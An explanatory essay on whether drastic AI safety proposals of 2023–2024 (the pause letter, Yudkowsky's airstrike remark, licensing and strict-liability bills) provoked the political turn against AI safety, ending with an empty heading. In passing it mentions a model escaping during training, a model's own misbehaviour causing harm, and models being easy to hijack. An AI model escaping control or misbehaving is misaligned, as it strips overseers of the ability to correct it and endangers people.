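# Maximalist AI safety proposals and the political backlash against AI safety

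## The claim and what it has to explain

As an aim of government policy, AI safety means preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a very large scale, whether because people misuse it (to make a biological weapon, for example) or because its developers lose control of it. Researchers had discussed such risks for years, but few politicians took an interest before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. From 2023, some advocates asked governments for drastic, or maximalist, measures: a halt to training the largest models, a permit requirement for training them, or strict liability and even prison for developers. Moderate proposals leave companies free to develop what they like and rely on disclosure, testing, incident reports, audits or voluntary standards.

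By early 2025 the United States government had turned against AI safety, and some other governments had become less supportive of it. Critics of the AI safety movement say its more drastic demands helped cause this, and a few people inside the movement agree. Many advocates reply that officials and companies fought modest proposals just as hard, so asking for less would have gained nothing.

Opposition to AI safety measures counts as a backlash only if officials withdrew support from the measures, or acted against them, in reaction to what advocates had asked for. An official who has never wanted AI rules merely disagrees with the advocates.

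### The turn from safety to opportunity

Official interest in AI safety peaked in the autumn of 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met prominent safety advocates several times. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht credits those meetings with producing the British AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), and the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. At the end of October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The Commerce Department soon set up its own safety institute.

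Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in June. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

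Opinion has moved again since then. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The turn that needs explaining is therefore a fairly narrow one, which happened between 2024 and early 2025 and went furthest in one government.

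### The overreach explanation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has long criticised what she calls AI panic. In *2024*, her review of the year for the technology blog Techdirt, written that December, she described a pattern: advocates frighten people with talk of human extinction, the fear lends support to their call for strict regulation, and then those who listened regret it.

Her account of the alarm covers the open letters of 2023 and a TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. She argues that in 2024 the movement's policy work became "more authoritarian" and the panic started to backfire once it "reached the point of practicality", when lawmakers had specific rules to consider. Her two cautionary examples are the European Union's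 AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. She blames the regret on an extreme ideology, vague drafting and a failure to consider trade-offs.

The best evidence of regret comes from Europe, but it fits the explanation rather badly. Weiss-Blatt quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, who conceded that the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who complained of regulatory barriers for young technology companies. In the words she quotes, neither man blamed warnings of extinction. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the drastic demands, and safety advocates mainly fought for one part of it, the rules on general-purpose models. Newsom is also an odd example of regret, since he had never endorsed SB 1047, the California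 bill he vetoed. Weiss-Blatt's case is strongest where she shows that the bill caught academics and start-up founders off guard and that they organised against it, which was a real setback.

Other critics have made the same argument. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* said lawmakers were swayed by one-sided stories from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, while mainstream experts got on with their work. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Dossier, a partisan newsletter, declared in *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* that the "doomers" had "overplayed their hand". Weiss-Blatt (2026) quoted the airstrike line again in a film review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, three years after the line appeared. Critics plainly find the maximalist demands useful, but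 it is harder to establish whether officials acted on them.

### Licences, liability, thresholds and preemption

Whether a given bill was an overreach depends on a few legal devices, and the two camps often describe the same bill differently.

Licensing means that a developer must have the government's permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. This changes the default, so that training or releasing a model is prohibited until an official approves it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted model legislation of this kind in 2024. Its announcement, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, lists permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new federal office and emergency powers.

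Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the staff cannot open her records. Under negligence, her family must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that a careful developer would have run. Under strict liability, the family need only show that the model caused the death, and the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 is about this distinction. Weiss-Blatt writes of its "strict developer liability provisions", while supporters say the bill only spelled out what reasonable care, the negligence standard, means for a frontier developer.

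A compute threshold decides which models a rule covers. Lawmakers cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is, so they count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, which a developer can estimate in advance. Proposed thresholds vary widely. The Center for AI Safety once proposed to ban open release above 10^23 operations, a line that Meta's Llama 2 had already crossed, as Weiss-Blatt points out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in 2026, starts at 10^26, a thousand times higher. A fixed threshold can also soon cover more models than expected. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, expected its proposed threshold of 10^25 to catch fewer than ten systems, but by December 2025, according to Weiss-Blatt, tens of models had passed it. A threshold is neither maximalist nor moderate in itself, because a legislature can use it to trigger a ban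 or only a duty to publish a safety plan.

Federal preemption means that national law overrides state law on the same matter. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the recent attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order assigning a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. Audits and incident reports are moderate measures. But an official may want to override state laws requiring them in order to get a single national rulebook, which is the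 industry's stated aim, so support for preemption does not by itself prove hostility to safety.

### The equal-hostility explanation

Supporters of SB 1047 remember it as a light-touch bill. It would have covered only very large or costly models and required their developers to write safety protocols, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Frontier companies fought it anyway, and it did not become law. Some advocates concluded that the companies would never accept a worthwhile policy, and that moderation had therefore achieved nothing. They would rather campaign for a pause to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme.

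The pattern extends beyond California. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an advocate's essay, points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and observes that only one side is organised at every stage. On this reading, money and interest explain the turn against AI safety. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* similarly says that the industry's vision of prosperity from generative AI drowned out the warnings.

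Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts from a wave of criticism in September 2026. He found that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or amplified much of it. He argues that these accounts commonly treated the very idea of government regulation of AI as extremism. If opponents will call any rule extreme, moderate proposals offer little protection. But Johnston also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and data on who spread the argument can't show whether it would have caught on if maximalists had never supplied the quotations.

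Another difficulty is that most of these examples come after the drastic demands of 2023. By the time a modest bill fails in 2024 or 2026, its audience already has a view of the people behind it.

### A middle view

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, comes closest to a position between the two. He thinks that advocates tried to do too much with a limited political opportunity and left behind an organised, well-funded opposition. They also damaged their credibility. To justify restrictive rules on technology that did not yet exist, they had to describe its dangers vividly, and politicians remembered the descriptions without the caveats. Some left briefings about AI and pathogens believing the danger was more urgent than the evidence then supported. When studies suggested that current biological risks were limited, the advocates who had relied on that example suffered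 for it. Rules aimed at future harms also impose immediate burdens without visibly improving anyone's life.

His most telling observation is that SB 1047's critics in academia and at smaller companies largely kept up their opposition after the bill's authors had made substantial concessions. He expected these critics to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and knew which attacks worked. Both camps can cite the continued opposition as evidence. Those who blame overreach will say the original draft turned critics against the later one, while those who think milder proposals would have met equal hostility will say the critics were never going to be satisfied.

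Leicht treats the proposals as only one cause of the backlash. In his later essay he also gives weight to the mood, which had swung against Democrats and technology regulation, and to safety policy's association with both. He objects to early binding regulation in general, not only to what radicals proposed. He thinks advocates should have spent those years building up the safety institutes, which had attracted little opposition. The American institute lost its name and perhaps some of its independence, but it has outlasted Biden's order, which partly supports his argument. He admits that the argument is weaker if AI risk arrives in a sudden jump, because there may then be no better moment to wait for.

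### What would count as evidence

The claim that maximalist proposals caused the backlash implies that officials would have turned against AI safety less sharply, later, or not at all if advocates had made only moderate proposals. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. A hypothetical senator might have favoured AI rules in 2023 and opposed them in 2025. In between, she heard a call for airstrikes on data centres, but she also lived through a presidential election and an investment boom, and lobbyists visited her office every week. She changed her mind after hearing the radical demands, but that doesn't show that they changed it. Leicht asks whether safety legislation is more likely now than if advocates had not pushed at all, but the overreach explanation requires a comparison with an equally large push for milder measures.

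The two explanations lead to different expectations, and those about timing are the easiest to check. If radical demands drove officials away, support should have fallen after the demands appeared, but at first it rose. The TIME article and an open letter calling for a six-month pause both date from March 2023, and the executive order and the Bletchley summit followed within eight months. So if overreach caused the backlash, it did so after a delay, presumably through the bills of 2024, as Weiss-Blatt supposes. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) appeared in May, before the veto and the election, and gave a commercial reason for the defeat: every competitor of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had embraced his belief in deploying AI quickly. But SB 1047 had by then been before the California legislature for three months, so the article's date fits either explanation.

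Officials' own words are a second kind of evidence. Officials who were repelled by the maximalists' demands would have good reason to say so, because a call for airstrikes is easy to criticize. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that in September 2026 Trump gave a different reason for refusing a slowdown, the race with China. But politicians choose reasons to suit their audience, so silence about the maximalists is only weak evidence against the overreach explanation, and an official who does cite them may be using a pretext.

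Milder proposals should fare better than radical ones if radicalism caused the backlash, and about as badly if it did not. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It looks as if the mild bill met the same hostility as radical ones, but hostility to earlier proposals could also have carried over to it. Leicht describes how a politician who hears a reframed proposal reflexively remembers that the other party wanted the same thing last year. A warm reception for a mild bill would therefore tell us more than a cold one, because it would be hard to explain if mild and radical proposals faced equal hostility.

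The best evidence would compare officials who encountered the radical demands with similar officials who never did. If the overreach claim is right, the second group should be less hostile to safety measures. Officials who never encountered the demands are hard to find in Washington, though, and those who did encounter them often sought them out. Some were persuaded by what they read. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, came to take extinction risk seriously through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt. It is unknown how many of his colleagues the book put off.

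## What the maximalist proposals asked for

The maximalist proposals of 2023 and 2024 differed a good deal in form. The two most famous were public statements with no legal force. Two senators wrote a short outline of a licensing law, and an advocacy group in Washington drafted a complete statute, including prison terms. Backers of one proposal did not necessarily support the others, though critics often treat them as a single programme.

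### The pause letter

The first proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the important developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had also advised on the text.

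The letter does not explain how a government moratorium would work, including which law it would rest on, who would inspect the laboratories, and what penalty a company would face for continuing. The meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4" was also unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested training compute as a measure but gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The institute also stressed that the pause would be narrow, since other AI research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and only a very small number of developers were capable of training such systems.

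Most of the letter's other requests were moderate. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories also asked for AI regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, a certification system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The exception was the requirement that the protocols make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial, which is very demanding for software that nobody fully understands. Still, someone who mainly wanted audits could sign in good conscience, and the institute acknowledged that some signatories did not agree with the whole letter, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people wanted a halt.

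### The TIME article and its retellings

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he predicted that building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large computing clusters and track all sales of GPUs, the chips used for training. They would also cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient.

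People remember Yudkowsky's proposal mainly for its enforcement measures. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted governments to prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange.

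Retellings of Yudkowsky's proposal were often cruder than the original. Futurism filed its story under the words "AI expert bomb datacenters" and summarised his solution as shutting everything down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. Other people accused him of calling for violence or nuclear strikes. He replied on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, arguing that every law ultimately rests on force and that he had simply been open about what enforcing his treaty might involve. He meant lawful force by states, which he distinguished from unlawful force. He had not proposed a nuclear first strike, and the nuclear risk he had in mind was that a nuclear power might retaliate after other states destroyed its data centre with conventional weapons.

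The charge that Yudkowsky was inciting private attacks or proposing to use nuclear weapons is therefore wrong, but so are the gentler accounts in which he merely wanted a treaty with proper enforcement. Treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to be ready to attack a state that had never agreed to the ban. He conceded that this was extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. An official could recoil from this proposal without misreading it. A commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly described it as a call for governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

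Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. None of the legislative proposals that followed in Washington included the airstrikes, so officials who opposed those proposals were objecting to other provisions.

### Licensing in the Senate

Licensing had support well outside the safety movement in 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. In June the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, told a House committee that the United States might need a new organisation to license AI software.

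Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their own plan on 7 September. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might share enforcement. Victims could sue over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

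This was a fairly light licensing plan. A developer would qualify by having the right procedures, and the senators did not say that it must prove each new model safe. They did not propose strict liability, a compute threshold or prison terms. Their plan was broader than most safety advocates' plans in that it also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Their examples of harm were deepfakes, election interference and sexual images of children, and they never mentioned extinction. Congress never enacted the framework.

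This history counts against the simplest version of the overreach explanation. Within six months of the pause letter, the head of a leading AI company and senators from both parties had all asked for licensing, a maximalist demand. Evidently an official in 2023 could support licensing without seeming extreme. The idea also outlived the framework. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) was another congressional plan for overseeing frontier models, now defunct. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the Trump administration had in effect created licensing, after the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access.

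### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy went much further than the senators. It posted its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 11 March 2024 and announced it on 9 April. In the group's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the danger themselves, so the government must monitor frontier AI and be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. The bill had no sponsor in Congress, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The group hoped congressional offices would borrow all or part of the bill.

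In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. A new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with less than 10^24 operations would start out as "low-concern", and their developers would have no duties. Systems above that threshold would be at least "medium-concern", and their developers would have to register and test them. Developers would need permits for "high-concern" systems, which are those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier. The agency would have a year to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern". It would also track high-performance AI hardware.

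A start-up planning to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the lowest threshold, would first have to register who was training the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they would use. It would also have to supply the model's final scores on benchmarks selected by the agency, which puzzled Mowshowitz because the model would not exist yet. The start-up would not need permission at this stage, but it would have to test the model every month during training.

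In the fourth month the model scores 80 per cent on one of the benchmarks that mark a high-concern system. The start-up must report the score and stop training. It now needs four permits: for its hardware, the training run, possessing the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and deploying the model to a particular set of users. Each permit covers one system or one collection of hardware, so a substantial change requires a new application. Developers of tools for specialised tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages, but a general-purpose model would presumably not qualify.

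In its application for the training permit, the start-up must specify the model's maximum intended capabilities and explain why they are safe. It needs a theory of how those capabilities will develop and a plan for what to do if that theory fails, which may mean halting the run completely. It must also protect against the model escaping during training. A randomly selected panel of three judges, with help from private technical evaluators, has 60 days to decide. The judges can approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on compute and liability insurance. If they refuse, the start-up can appeal to a board and then to the courts.

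The judges would have broad discretion. The proposal lists what they should consider but mostly leaves it to the agency to decide what an applicant must do to pass. One consideration is the applicant's reputation, so a company could meet every written requirement and still not get its permit. Mowshowitz, who supports permits in principle, worried that an administration might use this discretion to lock out newcomers or a businessman it disliked.

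Deployment would be harder still. The start-up would have to show that its model is "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it reliably behaves as intended, and that the company can trace how people use it and shut it down if necessary. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do most of this, because anyone can copy and alter the model. The drafters told the judges to weigh the benefits of open release fairly and not to refuse permits automatically. Mowshowitz thought the other criteria made this instruction meaningless, and that no high-concern model with open weights could pass. In practice, then, the permit system would have banned open-source developers from releasing models above a certain level of capability.

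If the model reaches the market and a criminal uses it in an attack on a hospital that kills a patient, the start-up is strictly liable. Liability is also joint and several, so the patient's family can collect the full sum from the start-up even if another company shares the blame. The start-up must then recover that company's share itself. The court may add punitive damages. The rules make an exception for bona fide error, but releasing the model openly is not a defence. If the model's own misbehaviour had caused the harm, the start-up also could not argue that the misbehaviour was unforeseeable.

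Criminal penalties would apply mainly to people who knowingly break the rules. An executive who continued training after being refused a permit, knowingly violated a permit's conditions or lied in an application would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this oddly gives a company that expects a refusal a reason not to apply. The president could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress, and then suspend permits, seize weights or stop frontier development.

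### How readers received the bill

Libertarian critics attacked the bill immediately. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. Chilson also objected to a provision on rules that Congress strikes down. Federal agencies may not reissue such a rule in substantially the same form, but the bill would treat a rule as new if the agency changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. Mowshowitz agreed that this provision should be removed.

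Another dispute was about what courts should do with any part of the law they found unconstitutional. The drafters wanted judges to amend that part to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution permits, instead of striking it out. The policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. That reading is too harsh, since the amended text would still have to be constitutional, but the drafters made it easy to reach by adding that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm.

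Mowshowitz called the bill serious and thoughtful. A political professional whom he asked to read it thought it well drafted and objected mainly to creating a new agency instead of using an existing one. But in April 2024, months before the election, Mowshowitz was already worried about overreach. He found some thresholds too low and the liability rules probably too severe, and he warned that going "too far too fast will only backfire". Jules Robins, who also read the bill, hoped that it would at least move the Overton window, while Chilson said that it should slam the window shut. Neither reported how any legislator had reacted.

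The Center for AI Policy followed its maximalist proposal of April 2024 with a more moderate one in July. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), the group sought consensus on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, because an election year left little room for major legislation. The revised bill in its *Model Legislation* (2025) still includes permits and emergency powers, and ties the permits to independent private audits.

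### Other plans of 2024

In March 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published an action plan it had written under a State Department contract. It recommended that Congress outlaw training above a compute threshold and require government permission above a lower one. The plan was not government policy. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the group's model bill as the counterpart to one part of Gladstone's plan. The group praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, non-profits and laboratories, but said it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the 284-page plan.

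A year after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute concentrated on liability and licensing. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (17 June 2024) replied to a policy paper by four senators. The institute proposed strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems, which it classed as an "abnormally dangerous activity". It reasoned that nobody can anticipate all the risks of such systems, so reasonable care cannot eliminate them, and victims would bear the remaining harm if the law required only reasonable care. For somewhat less capable systems it proposed a rebuttable presumption of negligence, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careless unless the developer proved otherwise. Systems built for a single field, such as medicine or finance, would stay under that field's existing law.

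The institute also wanted developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced system, and to carry the burden of proving it safe. Independent auditors could prohibit a release. This is less drastic than the Center for AI Policy's bill because the institute wanted a licence only for releasing a model, not for training one. But a company could still spend heavily on training a model and then not be allowed to sell it.

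*A Narrow Path*, an October 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, called for a longer prohibition that would prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. In a related brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI proposed a regulator that could ban specific capabilities, such as surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, even in models below the compute thresholds. This would let the regulator restrict a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but it would first need an agreed test for surpassing human intelligence.

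### The proposals by severity

The pause letter is the hardest proposal to rank by how much it would have prohibited and for how long. It would have stopped frontier training immediately, which no licensing plan would have done, but only for six months unless someone extended the pause.

| Proposal | Date | Main demand | Enforcement | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME | March 2023 | Indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs | International agreement, with airstrikes as a last resort | Magazine article |
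| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | No superintelligence for 20 years | National regulators and international agreements | Advocates' plan |
| Gladstone AI's action plan | March 2024 | Ban above one compute limit, permission above a lower one | Federal agency and criminal law | Commissioned report, not government policy |
| Model bill of the Center for AI Policy | April 2024 | Four permits for high-concern systems, strict liability | Federal agency, prison terms, emergency powers | Draft without a sponsor |
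| Pause letter of the Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Six-month halt above GPT-4 | Voluntary at first, then a government moratorium | Open letter |
| Senate recommendations of the Future of Life Institute | June 2024 | Licence before release, strict liability for the most advanced systems | Federal authority, auditors and courts | Advocates' recommendations |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | September 2023 | Licence that depends on safety procedures | Oversight body and private lawsuits | Senators' outline, not enacted |
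| Altman's testimony | May 2023 | Licence above a level of capability | Agency that can withdraw the licence | Oral proposal to a subcommittee |

Several of the compute thresholds were soon outdated. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, nine days after the Center for AI Policy announced its bill. The larger of the two versions had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so Meta used roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the bill's first threshold. Existing systems were exempt, but a company training a similar model after the bill became law would have had to register it and test it monthly. It would have needed permits only if the model also met the criteria for high concern.

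The Future of Life Institute's suggested thresholds could have required licences even for small models. It proposed that developers should have to undergo an audit and get a licence if a model exceeded any one of several limits, such as 10^25 training operations, 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion training tokens. The smaller version of Llama 3 had only 8 billion parameters and took less than 10^24 operations to train, and it could run on a good laptop. But Meta would have needed a licence for it because it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

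Later lawmakers mostly chose a higher threshold. California's 2025 disclosure law starts at 10^26 operations, and beginning in 2027 a state department must report each year on whether the threshold needs updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure for the combined total of the original training run and any substantial later modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A high threshold spares small developers, but it can miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26, even though American government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

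## Theory and experiments on how radical demands affect moderate ones

The maximalist proposals could have changed how officials saw the moderate ones, for better or for worse. Sociologists call this kind of influence the radical flank effect. The term comes from Herbert Haines, who published a study in 1984 of how Americans funded the civil rights movement. He looked at donations to seven major organisations, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a site that covers protest movements. White donors gave more to the moderate black organisations, according to a summary of his findings by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest. This was evidence against the common belief that black radicalism had caused a white backlash, which should have reduced their donations.

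Donation records can't show which way the influence ran, though. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics because a moderate group is already winning attention and support. Radical activity and donations to moderates would then rise together even if the radicals had no effect on donors. Officials also face a harder choice than donors, because an official who passes the moderates' bill has to consider what the rest of the movement will ask for next.

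### How a radical demand could help

Advocates of a pause often appeal to the Overton window. A politician who proposed to license AI developers might seem extreme at first. If well-known scientists then call for a complete halt and newspapers debate the idea, a halt becomes a position that some serious people hold. Licensing now falls between a halt and no rules at all, so she can support it safely. This works only if her audience treats the halt as one end of a legitimate debate. If people dismiss it as absurd, the window stays where it was, or it narrows because licensing now reminds them of the absurd idea. Neil Chilson reacted this way to the Center for AI Policy's model bill, saying that it should slam the window shut.

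The metaphor also doesn't distinguish between getting people to care about a problem and getting them to accept a remedy. The University of Copenhagen (2025) describes research by Clara Vandeweerdt, who found that people generally ranked climate change as a more important issue after seeing media coverage of disruptive protests. But in one of her examples, activists blocked a road to protest against new motorways in Denmark, and people who saw the protest were more likely to support the motorways. The backlash was small, and it may have been a reaction to the blocked road rather than to the demand. Still, a movement can evidently make people care more about an issue while reducing support for the policy it wants.

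Contrast could help moderates even if nobody takes the radical demand seriously. A senator might find a bill that only requires companies to publish a safety plan burdensome if she reads it alone, but very modest if she has just read about four permits and 25-year prison terms. This requires her to compare the two proposals. If she hears about them a year apart, or thinks of both as "AI regulation", her dislike of the radical proposal may make her view the bill less favourably. Psychologists call this opposite result assimilation.

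A third possible benefit is bargaining leverage. A negotiator opens with a large demand, then retreats to a smaller one, and the other side feels some pressure to give way in return. This works only if the negotiator can withdraw the larger demand. A moderate AI safety group can't promise that the radicals will stop campaigning for a shutdown, because the movement has no common leadership. The tactic also fails if the other side is happy with no agreement. A company that wants no law has little reason to compromise unless it expects something worse if the talks collapse. Leicht observed that critics of SB 1047 largely kept up their opposition after its backers had made concessions, which is some evidence against this theory.

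### How it could hurt

The simplest way a radical demand can harm moderate ones is through guilt by association. An official dislikes people who talk about bombing data centres. He then learns that the people who wrote a disclosure bill go to the same conferences, take money from the same donors and use the same vocabulary, and he dislikes them too, even if he has no view about the bill. The harm is smaller if he already knows and trusts the moderates, or can easily see how they differ from the radicals.

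Even an official who likes a modest bill as written may suspect that it is the first step to a ban. The suspicion has some basis, because a disclosure law, for example, needs a definition of a frontier model, a compute threshold and an office to receive the reports. Once these exist, a later legislature can change a few lines to make developers ask permission instead of report. The official needs to know whether the bill's authors are planning for this, and a radical demand from one of their allies may be a clue.

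### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. An official will back a disclosure bill if she thinks there is less than a 30 per cent chance that it is a step towards a ban. Her initial estimate is 20 per cent, so she would expect 20 of every 100 such bills to be first steps towards a ban and the other 80 to be only disclosure bills.

An ally of the bill's authors then calls for a shutdown of frontier AI. The official thinks such a call is twice as likely if the bill is a first step, because a movement planning a ban probably contains more people who say so openly. Suppose allies make the call in half of the first-step cases and in a quarter of the others. She would then hear it alongside 10 of the 20 first-step bills and 20 of the 80 others. Of these 30 bills, 10 are first steps, so her estimate of the chance that this bill is one rises from 20 to 33 per cent.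 She stops supporting the bill, although its text has not changed.

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Here the old odds are 1 to 4 and the ratio is 2, so the new odds are 1 to 2.

Suppose the moderates now publicly reject the call. The official thinks they would do this 40 per cent of the time if their bill is a first step and 80 per cent of the time if it is not, since people who privately want a ban would be reluctant to condemn one. That leaves 4 first-step bills and 16 innocent ones, so the chance that the bill is a first step falls back to 20 per cent and she supports it again. But if secret supporters of a ban would reject the call just as readily, the rejection is not evidence either way, and she stays at 33 per cent. Moderates are therefore more convincing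 when they lose something by rejecting the call, such as a donor or a friendship.

Suppose instead that the official never hears the ally's call, and a lobbyist simply tells her that the bill is a first step to a ban. If he would say this about any AI bill, she should keep her estimate at 20 per cent. Under the equal-hostility explanation, this is roughly what happened in Washington. A lobbyist with a genuine quotation has a stronger case, because he could not have produced it if nobody had called for a shutdown. But the quotation should change her estimate only if radicals are more likely to call for a shutdown when the bill is a first step, and not if they would have done so whatever the moderates were planning.

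By this standard, a careful official should have learned very little from the TIME article about the people who wrote later disclosure bills, because Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt regardless of what anyone else proposed. The Center for AI Policy, however, wrote both the model bill and the much milder action plan that followed it, so an official who had read both had some reason to wonder whether the group would stop at the milder plan.

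A call of this strength would also leave most officials' positions on the bill unchanged. An official who starts at 10 per cent ends up at 18 and still backs the bill, while one who starts at 35 already opposed it. Only those who start between about 18 and 30 per cent change sides. So radical demands could do real damage in a closely divided committee but almost none where most members have made up their minds.

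### Warnings that start a race

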